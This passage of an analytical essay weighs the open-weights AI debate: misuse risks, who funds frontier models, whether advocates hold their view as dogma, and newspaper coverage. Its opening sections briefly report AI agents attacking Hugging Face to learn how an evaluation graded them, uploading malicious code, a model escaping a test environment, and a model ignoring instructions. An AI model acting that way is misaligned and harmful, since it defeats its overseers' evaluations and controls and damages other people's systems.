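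A superintelligent AI that meant to take over would try to give no warning, so Alexander does favour acting early against that danger, but he doesn't think open models are its main source. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the closed labs don't have the problem under control either. If they solve it, he expects them to have about six months to prepare before open models reach the same level. That helps only if they use the time for safety, and Bostrom feared that competition would rule out such a pause.

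The incidents of 2026 support Alexander's doubts about the closed labs, because OpenAI kept its weights private and still failed to keep its agents under control. The most prominent example in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) is the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

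Open models have misbehaved as well. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests. Their developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines.

### Which assumptions have people tested?

Critics say support for open weights rests on an untested assumption, and they have a good case on one point. Advocates expect broad access to help defenders at least as much as attackers, but nobody has measured whether it does. A researcher could start by comparing how long flaws go unfixed, and how often attackers exploit them, before and after a major release.

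Critics have tested more of their case than advocates have, but mainly their claims about what models can do. Government institutes in two countries, a security firm and a competitor all found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking for an open model. In biology, the evidence that models help people beyond the planning stage is still weak. The critics' oldest assumption, that anyone with a published model could run a leading lab, was wrong. Amodei's view that attackers are at least as likely to benefit is no better tested than the signatories' view.

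Amodei is right that the uncertainty is a reason to test models before release, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken government restriction, can't be undone. Howard would reply that power is also hard to take back once a few companies or governments have it.

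## Who would pay for advanced models if the weights were free?

On 17 July 2026, as Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Dean Ball argued on X that free weights will slow AI down. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI action plan before joining OpenAI, thinks a lab that spends billions on a model can't earn the money back if an equally good one is soon free, so eventually only governments will pay for the best models. Advocates can explain who pays for open models that are some months behind the best closed ones, but they have a much weaker answer to who would pay for the best models if those were free too.

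### Ball's argument

The argument, which Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, and Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, both discuss, runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone with the hardware can host a published model, so competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it.
2. A closed lab can't charge much more than that for a model that is no better.
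3. If a free model soon matches every closed one, investors earn less from expensive training runs and pay for fewer of them.
4. In the end only the state will pay, and AI becomes "digital public infrastructure" instead of a product.

Ball calls this outcome "full AI communism". He is surprised that so many accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, support open weights. In his view, they confuse how fast AI reaches users with how fast it improves. Open models spread AI to users about as fast as closed ones do, but they slow the development of better models.

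Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that using AI on real problems is also a form of acceleration. According to Chizhik, Ball accepted this for the short term but not the long term. Chilson's reply is fair to accelerationists who mainly want AI to be used more widely, but it leaves open who will pay for the next model.

Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, compared Ball to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new brand of taco. Ball's employer does sell closed models, though it signed the pro-open letter about a week later. But Ball had expressed a similar worry in March, before Kimi K3 appeared, when he told Lambert in *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that a world of commoditised models would be "really bleak". He also called open weights "the insurance policy" against government control of AI in the same conversation.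 He seems to want open models to exist without dominating the market.

The third step depends on how long a closed lab stays ahead. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion developing a model and sells it for a year. After running costs, it earns $1 billion a month until a free model catches up and $0.2 billion a month afterwards. If it stays ahead for L months:

profit in billions = L × 1 + (12 − L) × 0.2 − 5

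In this invented example, a six-month lead over open models brings the lab a profit of $2.2 billion, while a three-month lead brings a loss of $0.2 billion. The lab breaks even at 3.25 months. Investors might therefore care a great deal whether open models are six months behind or three. A cheap closed rival would reduce profits just as much, so the problem isn't specific to open weights.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. If investors stop paying, governments may also refuse to pay, in which case AI would improve more slowly. Some people in Ball's industry might accept slower progress. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter that July asking for the means to slow automated AI development. A shortage of revenue would be a clumsy way to do that, because it would not slow a government that builds models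 in secret.

### What a leading model costs

Some advocates answer Ball by pointing to open source software, which has lasted for decades without running out of money. Artzi thinks AI differs in an important way, because training a model takes a great deal of hardware and electricity as well as labour. Engineers can choose to donate their time, as they do for open source, even though a good engineer's time is expensive, but somebody has to buy the hardware and electricity.

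The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that costs were growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. These figures cover only the final run, not the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models a company pays for beforehand. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024.

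Volunteers can't contribute anything close to this. A thousand volunteer programmers would contribute about $18 million of work a year, at Lakhani and Wolf's estimate of $354 a week each, but that work wouldn't pay for chips. The volunteers who trained BLOOM were able to because they could use a French public supercomputer.

| Who | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |
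| OpenAI | Computing for research and development, 2024 | About $5 billion |
| Z.ai | The same, year to mid-2025 | $216 million |
| MiniMax | The same, year to September 2025 | $141 million |
| Ai2 | Budget, by Lambert's rough figure | About $100 million |
| 1,000 volunteer programmers | A year's unpaid work | About $18 million |

Anthropic's figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* and presumably includes running models for customers, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Even so, Z.ai and MiniMax built useful models for a small fraction of what OpenAI spent, possibly because companies behind the leaders can skip many failed experiments. If so, they should be able to put a larger share of their computing budget into final runs. MiniMax's share was larger, at 23%, but Z.ai's 12% was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to draw a conclusion.

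Distillation would be another way to save money. If Chinese labs are doing it, as they are accused of, Artzi writes that open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". That would make Ball's problem worse for advocates, because a fall in the closed labs' spending would eventually slow progress on open models too.

### Replies from economics

Stout answers that "A commodity is not communism". Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Open source software fits that description, and private companies and volunteers supply it without the state having to. Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS, and companies then made money from what they built on it, including Android and cloud computing. This is a good answer to the charge of communism but a weaker one on funding, because Linux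 needed mostly labour.

Open weights could end investment in the best models even if those models are very valuable, though Stout also says that Ball can't claim both. Investment depends on how much of that value the developer can collect before others copy the model. Similarly, a new drug may be worth billions to patients and still lose money for its inventor if rivals can copy it within weeks.

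In *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* (2026), the programmer Tom Bedor uses Uber to explain why companies would pay for software they share. Uber needs programming frameworks, web software and data tools that don't distinguish it from its competitors. It makes sense for companies to share the cost of such tools and compete on what customers notice. Bedor expects chip makers, start-ups and large customers to treat models the same way, and thinks Google and Meta might give away models to stop OpenAI from building an advertising business.

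All this works only if models become as ordinary as web software, which Bedor admits "remains to be seen". That is already plausible for models that summarise emails. But a company that owns the best model for designing drugs has a strong reason to keep it private, because the model distinguishes it from competitors. Bedor also concedes that large customers aren't yet very active in developing open models, so that part of the answer is a prediction.

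Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026) that the closed labs will be fine. He starts from the fact that somebody still has to pay to run a free model. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and OpenAI's Sol cost $30, but Kimi reportedly needs many more tokens for the same work. If it used twice as many, its output would cost as much as Sol's.

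Thompson then considers a market where every model can do the job and only cost matters. Suppose three suppliers can each produce ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and customers want 25 units at $20. The price settles near $20 because customers need the most expensive supplier too. The cheapest supplier earns a profit of $10 a unit, and the most expensive earns none. Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the cheapest suppliers because they reach a given level of ability months before anyone else and have that time to make it cheaper to run. They also learn from how customers use their models, and programmers tend to stay with the tools they started with.

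This explains how a closed lab could make a profit beside free models, but not whether the profit would be large enough. The lab also has to pay for its next model, while a company that merely hosts Kimi doesn't. The lab therefore needs:

(price − its own cost per task) × number of tasks ≥ cost of the next model

A lab that spent $5 billion training a model and had an advantage of five cents a task would have to sell 100 billion tasks to recover the training cost. Thompson expects the business of running models to grow much faster than the cost of training them. That growth could let labs recover their spending, but the essay gives no figures for either, or for what labs and their rivals pay to run a model.

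Investment hasn't fallen so far. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the quarter when Moonshot released K3's weights. However, Thompson points out that a shortage of computing is keeping prices high, so Ball's argument hasn't been properly tested. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, suggests that American labs may have found the limit of what customers will pay for the newest models. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026), one investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

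### Ways to pay for open models

Nvidia has made the largest known commitment, a five-year, $26 billion plan to sell chips by giving away models. That is $5.2 billion a year, about what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Anthropic now spends nearly twice that in three months. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* lists three reasons Nvidia might stop: its models could compete too well with its biggest customers, those customers could switch to their own chips, or Nvidia could decide to keep its best models private.

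Moonshot is using the K3 licence to collect money from hosts. It has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. The talks were at an early stage, and Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that the companies still had to agree on how to audit token counts. Alibaba was preparing a similar licence for its next large model, according to Exploring ChatGPT (2026).

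With a 30% share, Moonshot would receive $1 billion a year only if hosts earned $3.3 billion from K3. Trend Hunter's *Moonshot AI Raises $2B for Its Kimi K2.6 Product* (2026) reports that Moonshot's yearly revenue had only just passed $200 million in April, when it was also raising about $2 billion from investors. For now, investors are funding much of Moonshot's open-weight work, and they will want a return.

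Such licences answer part of Ball's argument, because hosts that owe Moonshot a share can't cut prices as far, but they do so by making the weights less free. They also weaken one of Stout's points. He doubts that Chinese labs are selling below cost to drive out competitors, since a lab that gives its models away could hardly raise prices later. That is true of weights the lab has already published, but it can set more expensive terms for its next model, and Moonshot's terms became stricter between K2 and K3.

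A developer can also sell a model first and publish it later. In the invented example above, a lab that waited six months would make its profit before anyone could download the weights. Meta did something like this when it released Muse Spark Open after launching a better closed model. Delaying release may be the most reliable way to pay for openness without outside money, and it would suit scientists who can work with older models. It would not satisfy Howard, who worries about the people who have the best model in the meantime. The delay protects the lab's revenue only if no rival publishes an equally good model sooner.

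Philanthropy has paid for fully open models, but not for leading ones. Lambert, then at Ai2, told Ball that raising another budget like Ai2's would mostly mean "befriending a billionaire". According to TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025), he argued in 2025 for public funding instead, because researchers were moving from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen. That August he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) to build support for American alternatives.

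Switzerland has gone further. A public consortium there trained a model called Apertus on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Ball fears that this sort of public funding leads to communism, but in March he described a much larger version, a global consortium with money from sovereign wealth funds, as "democratic socialism". Apertus doesn't compete with the best closed models, though, and Lambert doubts that such national projects affect the most advanced AI at all.

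Lambert's long-term answer is a consortium of companies that use open models. If 50 of them shared a $5 billion development bill, each would pay $100 million. But a company that stayed out could still download the weights for free. Lambert suggests giving members early access and some say over the models' design. He also admits his instinct is that such a consortium would fail, because training a good model takes focus and a committee has many users to please.

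### An answer or an assumption?

Some advocates assume an answer. *Histomat of F/OSS*, a blog post that praises Apertus, predicts that open models "will almost certainly win" because openness has won before. The signatories of the July letter ask for public help but don't say who should pay to train the models they want everyone to have.

Lambert wrote in March that he felt the need for open models more than ever, but added, "What I don't know is how to fund and organize that." He also told Ball that AI would not be sustainable if everything were open. So one of the best-known advocates of open models accepts a good part of Ball's argument, but still wants them alongside closed ones.

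There is enough money for that more modest goal. Z.ai's research computing cost about twice Ai2's whole budget. A government or a group of large companies could afford that, though the cost is rising and may depend on closed labs continuing to pay for the first discoveries. Open models that match the best closed ones, however, need billions of dollars every year from companies that could change their minds, and no existing way of paying has yet proved able to support such a model for long.

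## Do advocates hold the position as a dogma?

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called open source advocates "highly tribal and ideological" in 2023 and doubted that any evidence would change their minds. If he is right, their position is a dogma, a belief they would keep regardless of the evidence. Some prominent advocates have since admitted serious risks, and at least one has described findings that might justify regulation. Others defend openness without naming any exception. Advocates in turn accuse their critics of panic, conspiracy or commercial scheming.

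### The exchange of 2023

The remark came in the comments on an issue of the newsletter. Mowshowitz had written there that people would have to prevent sufficiently powerful open source AI if they wanted to live. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had repeatedly advised critics not to antagonise open source programmers, but Mowshowitz didn't see how to avoid it. Another commenter objected that critics were fighting the wrong battle, and in an "unusually tribalist" way.

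Mowshowitz replied that the tribalism came mainly from advocates of open weights. He said that most of them refused to compromise, never admitted a downside and routinely attacked their opponents' motives, and that they treated every release that didn't cause a catastrophe as further proof that openness was good. He couldn't think of one leading advocate who had named evidence that would change their mind, other than a catastrophe that would kill most people.

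The other commenter thought the advocates were reasonable people holding on to a norm that had worked very well for "basically every technology so far" and was still producing useful safety research. The commenter expected them to become less enthusiastic once there were clearer examples of misuse, and expected those examples to come before superintelligent AI. The commenter also thought that most people respond less to abstract arguments than AI safety researchers do and more to what everyone around them thinks, and that even the most reasonable people rally to their group when somebody attacks it.

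Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on open-source AI*, similarly argued that people should have "a strong prior favoring open source", because it has driven technical progress for decades even though the idea seemed counterintuitive at first. (A prior is what someone believes before looking at the specific case.) Someone can hold this prior and still see where openness might fail. Ngo also warns that attackers may far outpace defenders in the long run, because AI will help people invent new weapons of mass destruction while human bodies stay as vulnerable as ever.

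### How a strong prior differs from a dogma

A critic who has seen advocates respond to only one incident may be unable to tell a dogmatic advocate from one who is confident but open to evidence. Suppose an advocate is 95% sure that publishing powerful models does more good than harm, or odds of 19 to 1. An incident then occurs that is four times as likely if the advocate is wrong. The odds fall to 19 to 4, so the advocate is still 83% sure and will probably go on opposing restrictions. A second such incident lowers the figure to 54%, and a third to 23%. An advocate who starts out 100% sure stays 100% sure after any number of incidents.

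Nor is it dogmatic to take comfort from releases that cause no harm. Suppose a release leads to disaster one time in a hundred if powerful open models are fairly safe, and one time in ten if they are dangerous. The odds that they are fairly safe then change as follows:

after a quiet release: odds × (0.99 ÷ 0.90) = odds × 1.1

after a disaster: odds × (0.01 ÷ 0.10) = odds × 0.1

One disaster should therefore offset the evidence from about 24 releases without one. Mowshowitz's complaint is fair against an advocate who counts the harmless releases but would explain away the disaster. It is also partly fair when advocates treat old releases as evidence about new ones, because the harmless record of a model that can't write exploits is almost no evidence about one that can.

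### What advocates have conceded

Some advocates admitted downsides before Mowshowitz wrote. In its 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI conceded that publishing the model might speed up work on more capable ones. Mowshowitz said "mostly", so one counterexample doesn't refute the charge, but by 2026 such admissions had become common.

NVIDIA and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They discussed those risks for two sentences and began the next one with "But". Admitting a risk is easy for an advocate whose recommendation would stay the same however large the risk turned out to be, so it matters more whether the signatories would ever accept restrictions.

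The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and oppose "premature restrictions", which implies that they might accept some restrictions later. But they don't say how much harm would be enough or who would have to demonstrate it. A signatory could apply this standard honestly, or could keep saying forever that it's too early. The standard also requires somebody to suffer harm first, which critics object to because nobody can take back a model once it's released.

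Nvidia was less forthcoming in its own statements. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the company accepted that people can misuse open models but said the risks are "not unique to open systems". That fits poorly with the letter's word "distinct". Attackers misuse closed models too, but a closed model's developer can close their accounts. Jensen Huang's post introducing the letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), lists only benefits of open models. Huang also wrote that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier. Someone who held openness as the kind of dogma Stallman's critics describe would be unlikely to say that.

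Nathan Lambert went further than the signatories, three months before them and in a less conciliatory tone. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, the model that could build exploits by itself, and some people argued that an open model with the same skills would be a disaster. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert replied that similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 "came and went". But he took this alarm more seriously, because he thought weak computer systems were a more tangible problem than the hypothetical risks people had raised about GPT-4. He accepted that there was "a chance that cybersecurity abuse is a red line", beyond which releasing a model would become "morally grey". He thought developers of open image generators were already well past a red line, since anyone can use those models to make sexual deepfakes of people without their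 consent.

Lambert also said what he would want to know:

- whether open models were keeping up with closed ones on hacking in particular, or only on other kinds of programming
- how much Mythos had really changed the state of computer security, as measured by someone other than Anthropic
- if open models were keeping up and Mythos wasn't helping defenders much, how to monitor the dangerous skills of open models and, "if needed", try to regulate them

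This is close to what Mowshowitz said no leading advocate had offered. Lambert named findings that could emerge without most people dying, and a policy change that might follow from them. The change is modest, and he ruled out a general ban because another country would then build the best open models and the country with the ban would lose its influence over them.

Some of the questions on Lambert's list now have at least partial answers. He had called it "a total blessing" that open models arrive 6 to 18 months after closed labs have the same ability. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched it at building exploits. Lambert had also guessed that such an open model might have 8 trillion weights and need about a hundred advanced chips, at some $10,000 a day, which most attackers couldn't afford. GLM-5.3's predecessor has 744 billion weights, less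 than a tenth as many. If GLM-5.3 is a similar size, far more people can run it than Lambert expected.

The other condition, that Mythos wasn't helping defenders much, seems not to have been met, since defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. So Lambert's own test didn't clearly require a change of policy from him in October, when he still saw the system coping. His April essay is the best defence against the suspicion that he accepts each new fact but always reaches the same conclusion, because he wrote down what would matter before he knew how things would turn out.

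Yoav Artzi, a Cornell computer scientist whose research depends on open models, concedes that safeguards on closed models make them safer, even though they can fail, as advocates often argue. He compares this to a pistol, which is safer in a locked cabinet than on a table even if the cabinet isn't foolproof. He adds that a small, stable group of large companies may be easier to regulate, and that it helps to have somebody to hold liable when a model breaks into your system. These arguments deserve extra weight because they favor the side that threatens his own research.

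### Statements that admit no exception

Other advocates write as if there were nothing to concede. Jeffries calls open source "an unequivocal force for good" and says of the companies and activists who would restrict open source AI, "They must be stopped." The first phrase describes software, where it is exaggerated but not absurd. Jeffries then uses open source software's record to defend downloadable AI models, without saying whether any model could be too dangerous to publish.

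Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of the licensing proposal, describes a 2023 seminar where its authors questioned Jeremy Howard, the fast.ai co-founder who opposed licensing. They asked whether it would still be good to publish an AI system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. According to O'Keefe, Howard replied that AI is not like an atom bomb. O'Keefe thought this was a fine belief but a poor answer, because it didn't say what the right policy would be if the belief were wrong, or admit that anyone could reasonably be unsure.

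Refusing a hypothetical question is better evidence of dogma than strong language is, because the question is about what would change the person's mind. But O'Keefe was Howard's opponent in that discussion, and people often brush aside a comparison they think is loaded. Howard also does part of what O'Keefe asked for in his essay, where he argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, keeping it in a few hands is the greater danger. But he doesn't settle the case that the atom bomb comparison was meant to raise, where a single user could do damage that everyone else together couldn't prevent.

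Critics also make sweeping statements. Mowshowitz headed a section of the newsletter "Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", though the text granted that open models have benefits, including for safety research. A commenter elsewhere online complained that it was very unclear which future models safety advocates would allow anyone to publish, and thought this uncertainty caused much of the worry among open-weight advocates. The complaint is fair. Critics who ask what harm would justify restrictions should be able to say which tests a model would have to pass before release. Dario Amodei has at least said that models without dangerous abilities should be free to circulate.

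### Did clearer misuse change their minds?

The 2023 commenter predicted that it would. What happened in July 2026 seems at first to count against that prediction. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the clearest example so far of AI doing serious damage, and within weeks hundreds of organisations had signed the letter in favour of open weights.

But the agents ran on closed models, and Hugging Face used an open one to investigate the attack. If anything, the attack gave advocates some reason to favor open weights more. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by early October, so the commenter's prediction, which concerned clear misuse of an open model, remains largely untested.

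The commenter also said that people rally when somebody attacks their group. The letter's timing fits that claim, since it appeared while officials in Washington were reportedly discussing a ban on Chinese open models. But commercial interest would explain the signatures just as well. A company's signature shows what the company wants from the government, and very little about whether its employees could change their minds.

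The software vulnerabilities of October came closer to testing whether advocates hold the position as a dogma. Lambert responded by asking in public whether he had been wrong, as the commenter would have predicted, but Lambert had already shown more doubt than most advocates.

### The charge in reverse

Howard's essay began as a review meant to find weaknesses in the licensing proposal, a 2023 paper on "frontier AI regulation". He described the proposal as part of a long history of "elite panic", in which people with power overestimate how badly the public will behave if trusted with power, and warned that licensing could undo the gains of the Enlightenment. In effect, Howard accused safety researchers of keeping a belief for reasons other than evidence, as Mowshowitz had accused advocates of doing.

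O'Keefe replied in a later online discussion that page 31 of the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's main points. Several of its authors had been writing about concentrated power for years, and O'Keefe's first major publication in the field was about it. O'Keefe thought Howard was angry because licensing seemed morally outrageous to him, and that a politer paper would therefore not have prevented the anger. Another participant replied that if concentrated power is the main danger, one mention on page 31 isn't enough.

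Both had a point, and O'Keefe came to agree that the paper should have said more about centralisation. O'Keefe also agreed that people should start from a presumption in favour of open source, and said Howard's essay had done good by making people think harder about the trade-offs. But O'Keefe objected to treating people who want exceptions as enemies. That complaint is narrower than Mowshowitz's, and better, because advocates can accept it and keep their presumption, as long as they accept that the presumption can have limits.

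Other advocates suspect a plot. Jeffries writes of a "loosely knit group of AI opponents" who want to crush open source AI completely. At Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that some supporters of open weights blame the loose network of AI safety advocates he belongs to. He calls this inference reasonable, since nobody can permanently control a model that anyone can retrain, but mistaken. He says most safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral", and he knows of none that focuses mainly on opposing open weights. A few have proposed policies that would rule out some open models, but he says they don't celebrate this side effect. Alexander is an insider with an interest in calming the dispute, and he admits that he may not be fully up to date. Mowshowitz did want to stop powerful open models, so the accusation is true of some critics, even if not of most.

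Critics accuse closed labs of regulatory capture. According to Axios, White House adviser David Sacks and others say that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Anthropic's support for a Massachusetts bill in the summer of 2026 is some evidence against this in its case, because the bill's requirements would apply to Anthropic too. The bill required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these provisions. But a large company can pay for regular tests more easily than a start-up can, so even a bill that burdens its supporters may help them against smaller rivals.

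Accusations like these can turn a strong prior into a dogma. An advocate who thinks every warning is a sales tactic or part of a conspiracy has a reason to ignore each one, and will stay just as confident no matter how many there are. It was reasonable to discount Anthropic's report on a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, but not to ignore the similar findings of American and Japanese government institutes. Critics run the same risk when they attribute every argument for openness to tribalism or Nvidia's chip sales. Artzi thinks the debate sometimes seems "intentionally shallow", as if everyone wanted to avoid complications that don't suit them.

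### How newspapers present the debate

Most people meet these arguments in the news. *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* (Paris, Guo and Moon, 2025) studied 223 newspaper articles published between January 2020 and March 2025. It covers the United States, France and China because companies there release important open models. Of the articles, 65 came from Le Monde, 54 from China Daily, 45 from the Wall Street Journal, 32 from the New York Times, 22 from the Washington Post and five from USA Today.

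The three researchers, at McGill University, searched Google and the newspapers' websites for phrases such as "open source AI" and "open weights", with French equivalents for Le Monde. They kept an article if at least one sentence was entirely about openness in AI. One of them, who is fluent in French and English, then read every article in full, noted how it defined and discussed openness, and grouped the notes into themes. This method is good for identifying the kinds of things newspapers print, but the exact counts are less certain because another reader might have sorted some passages differently.

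Only 16 of the articles appeared before June 2023, and more than a third came out in the ten weeks after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The largest group, 94 articles, was mainly about a company or a new model, while 25 were mainly about safety and security.

More than nine in ten of the English-language articles used the term "open source" for an AI system, and only four used "open weight". Across the whole sample, seventeen articles called AI systems "open source software" and four called them "free software". When journalists explained what openness meant, they usually described software. Of the 92 definitions in the articles, 35 mentioned source code, six mentioned weights and four mentioned data.

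Some of the errors would mislead a reader deciding what to trust. USA Today called DeepSeek's app "completely open-source", but the company had published the model's weights, not the app's code. The New York Times wrote that Meta had given away the first LLaMA as open source software, but Meta approved academics' access case by case and tried to have leaked copies removed. Le Monde described OpenAI's GPT-2 as open in one article and closed in another.

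The researchers also recorded which arguments appeared, and how often journalists presented them as somebody's opinion or as a matter of dispute:

| Type of argument | Articles with at least one | Passages presented as opinion or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to society | 147 (66%) | 56% |
| Risks to society | 71 (32%) | 64% |
| Benefits to companies | 59 (26%) | 38% |

Journalists mentioned benefits about twice as often as risks, partly because China Daily, which supplied almost a quarter of the articles, consistently praised openness and never mentioned that anyone disagreed. Stories about product launches also tend to focus on the product's benefits. Journalists were most careful with the claim that openness makes AI safer or more secure, which they presented as opinion or as disputed 87% of the time.

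Paris and colleagues found that newspapers usually framed the matter as a choice between open and closed. When Mistral released both open and closed models, for example, Le Monde questioned its commitment to openness. Few articles mentioned that a developer can open only some parts of a system, or adjusted the arguments to the kind of AI, though publishing a deepfake generator carries different risks from publishing a program that sorts films by genre. This framing often came from the people journalists quoted. Very few of the executives, engineers, researchers and officials expressed a nuanced view. Some said that openness makes the whole world safer, while others compared it to publishing the secrets of the Manhattan Project.

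This is good evidence that the public debate was too crude for the subject, at least in these six newspapers. More careful positions existed elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, wrote a report to get beyond the choice between "open" and "closed". The study also gives some support to the criticism that the word "open" makes people expect the benefits of open source software from models that can't provide them.

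But it can't show what advocates privately believe. Its subject is articles, and an advocate appears in an article only if a journalist chose to quote them. Suppose one advocate in ten admits no exceptions, and journalists are ten times as likely to quote that one as any of the others, because a flat statement makes better copy:

share of quotations from the absolutists = (0.1 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 53%

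A reader would then think most advocates were dogmatic when 90% of them weren't, and would misjudge critics in the same way. The researchers found overstatement on both sides.

People also speak differently to reporters than to colleagues. A company's spokesperson may leave out private doubts, and a campaigner who fears a ban may choose not to mention exceptions for now. The study ends in March 2025, before Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and GLM-5.3, so it can't show whether any of these changed advocates' minds. To find out whether advocates hold the position as a dogma, a researcher would have to ask a broad sample of them, in confidence, what they would accept as evidence against open release, and then ask the same people again after that evidence appeared.
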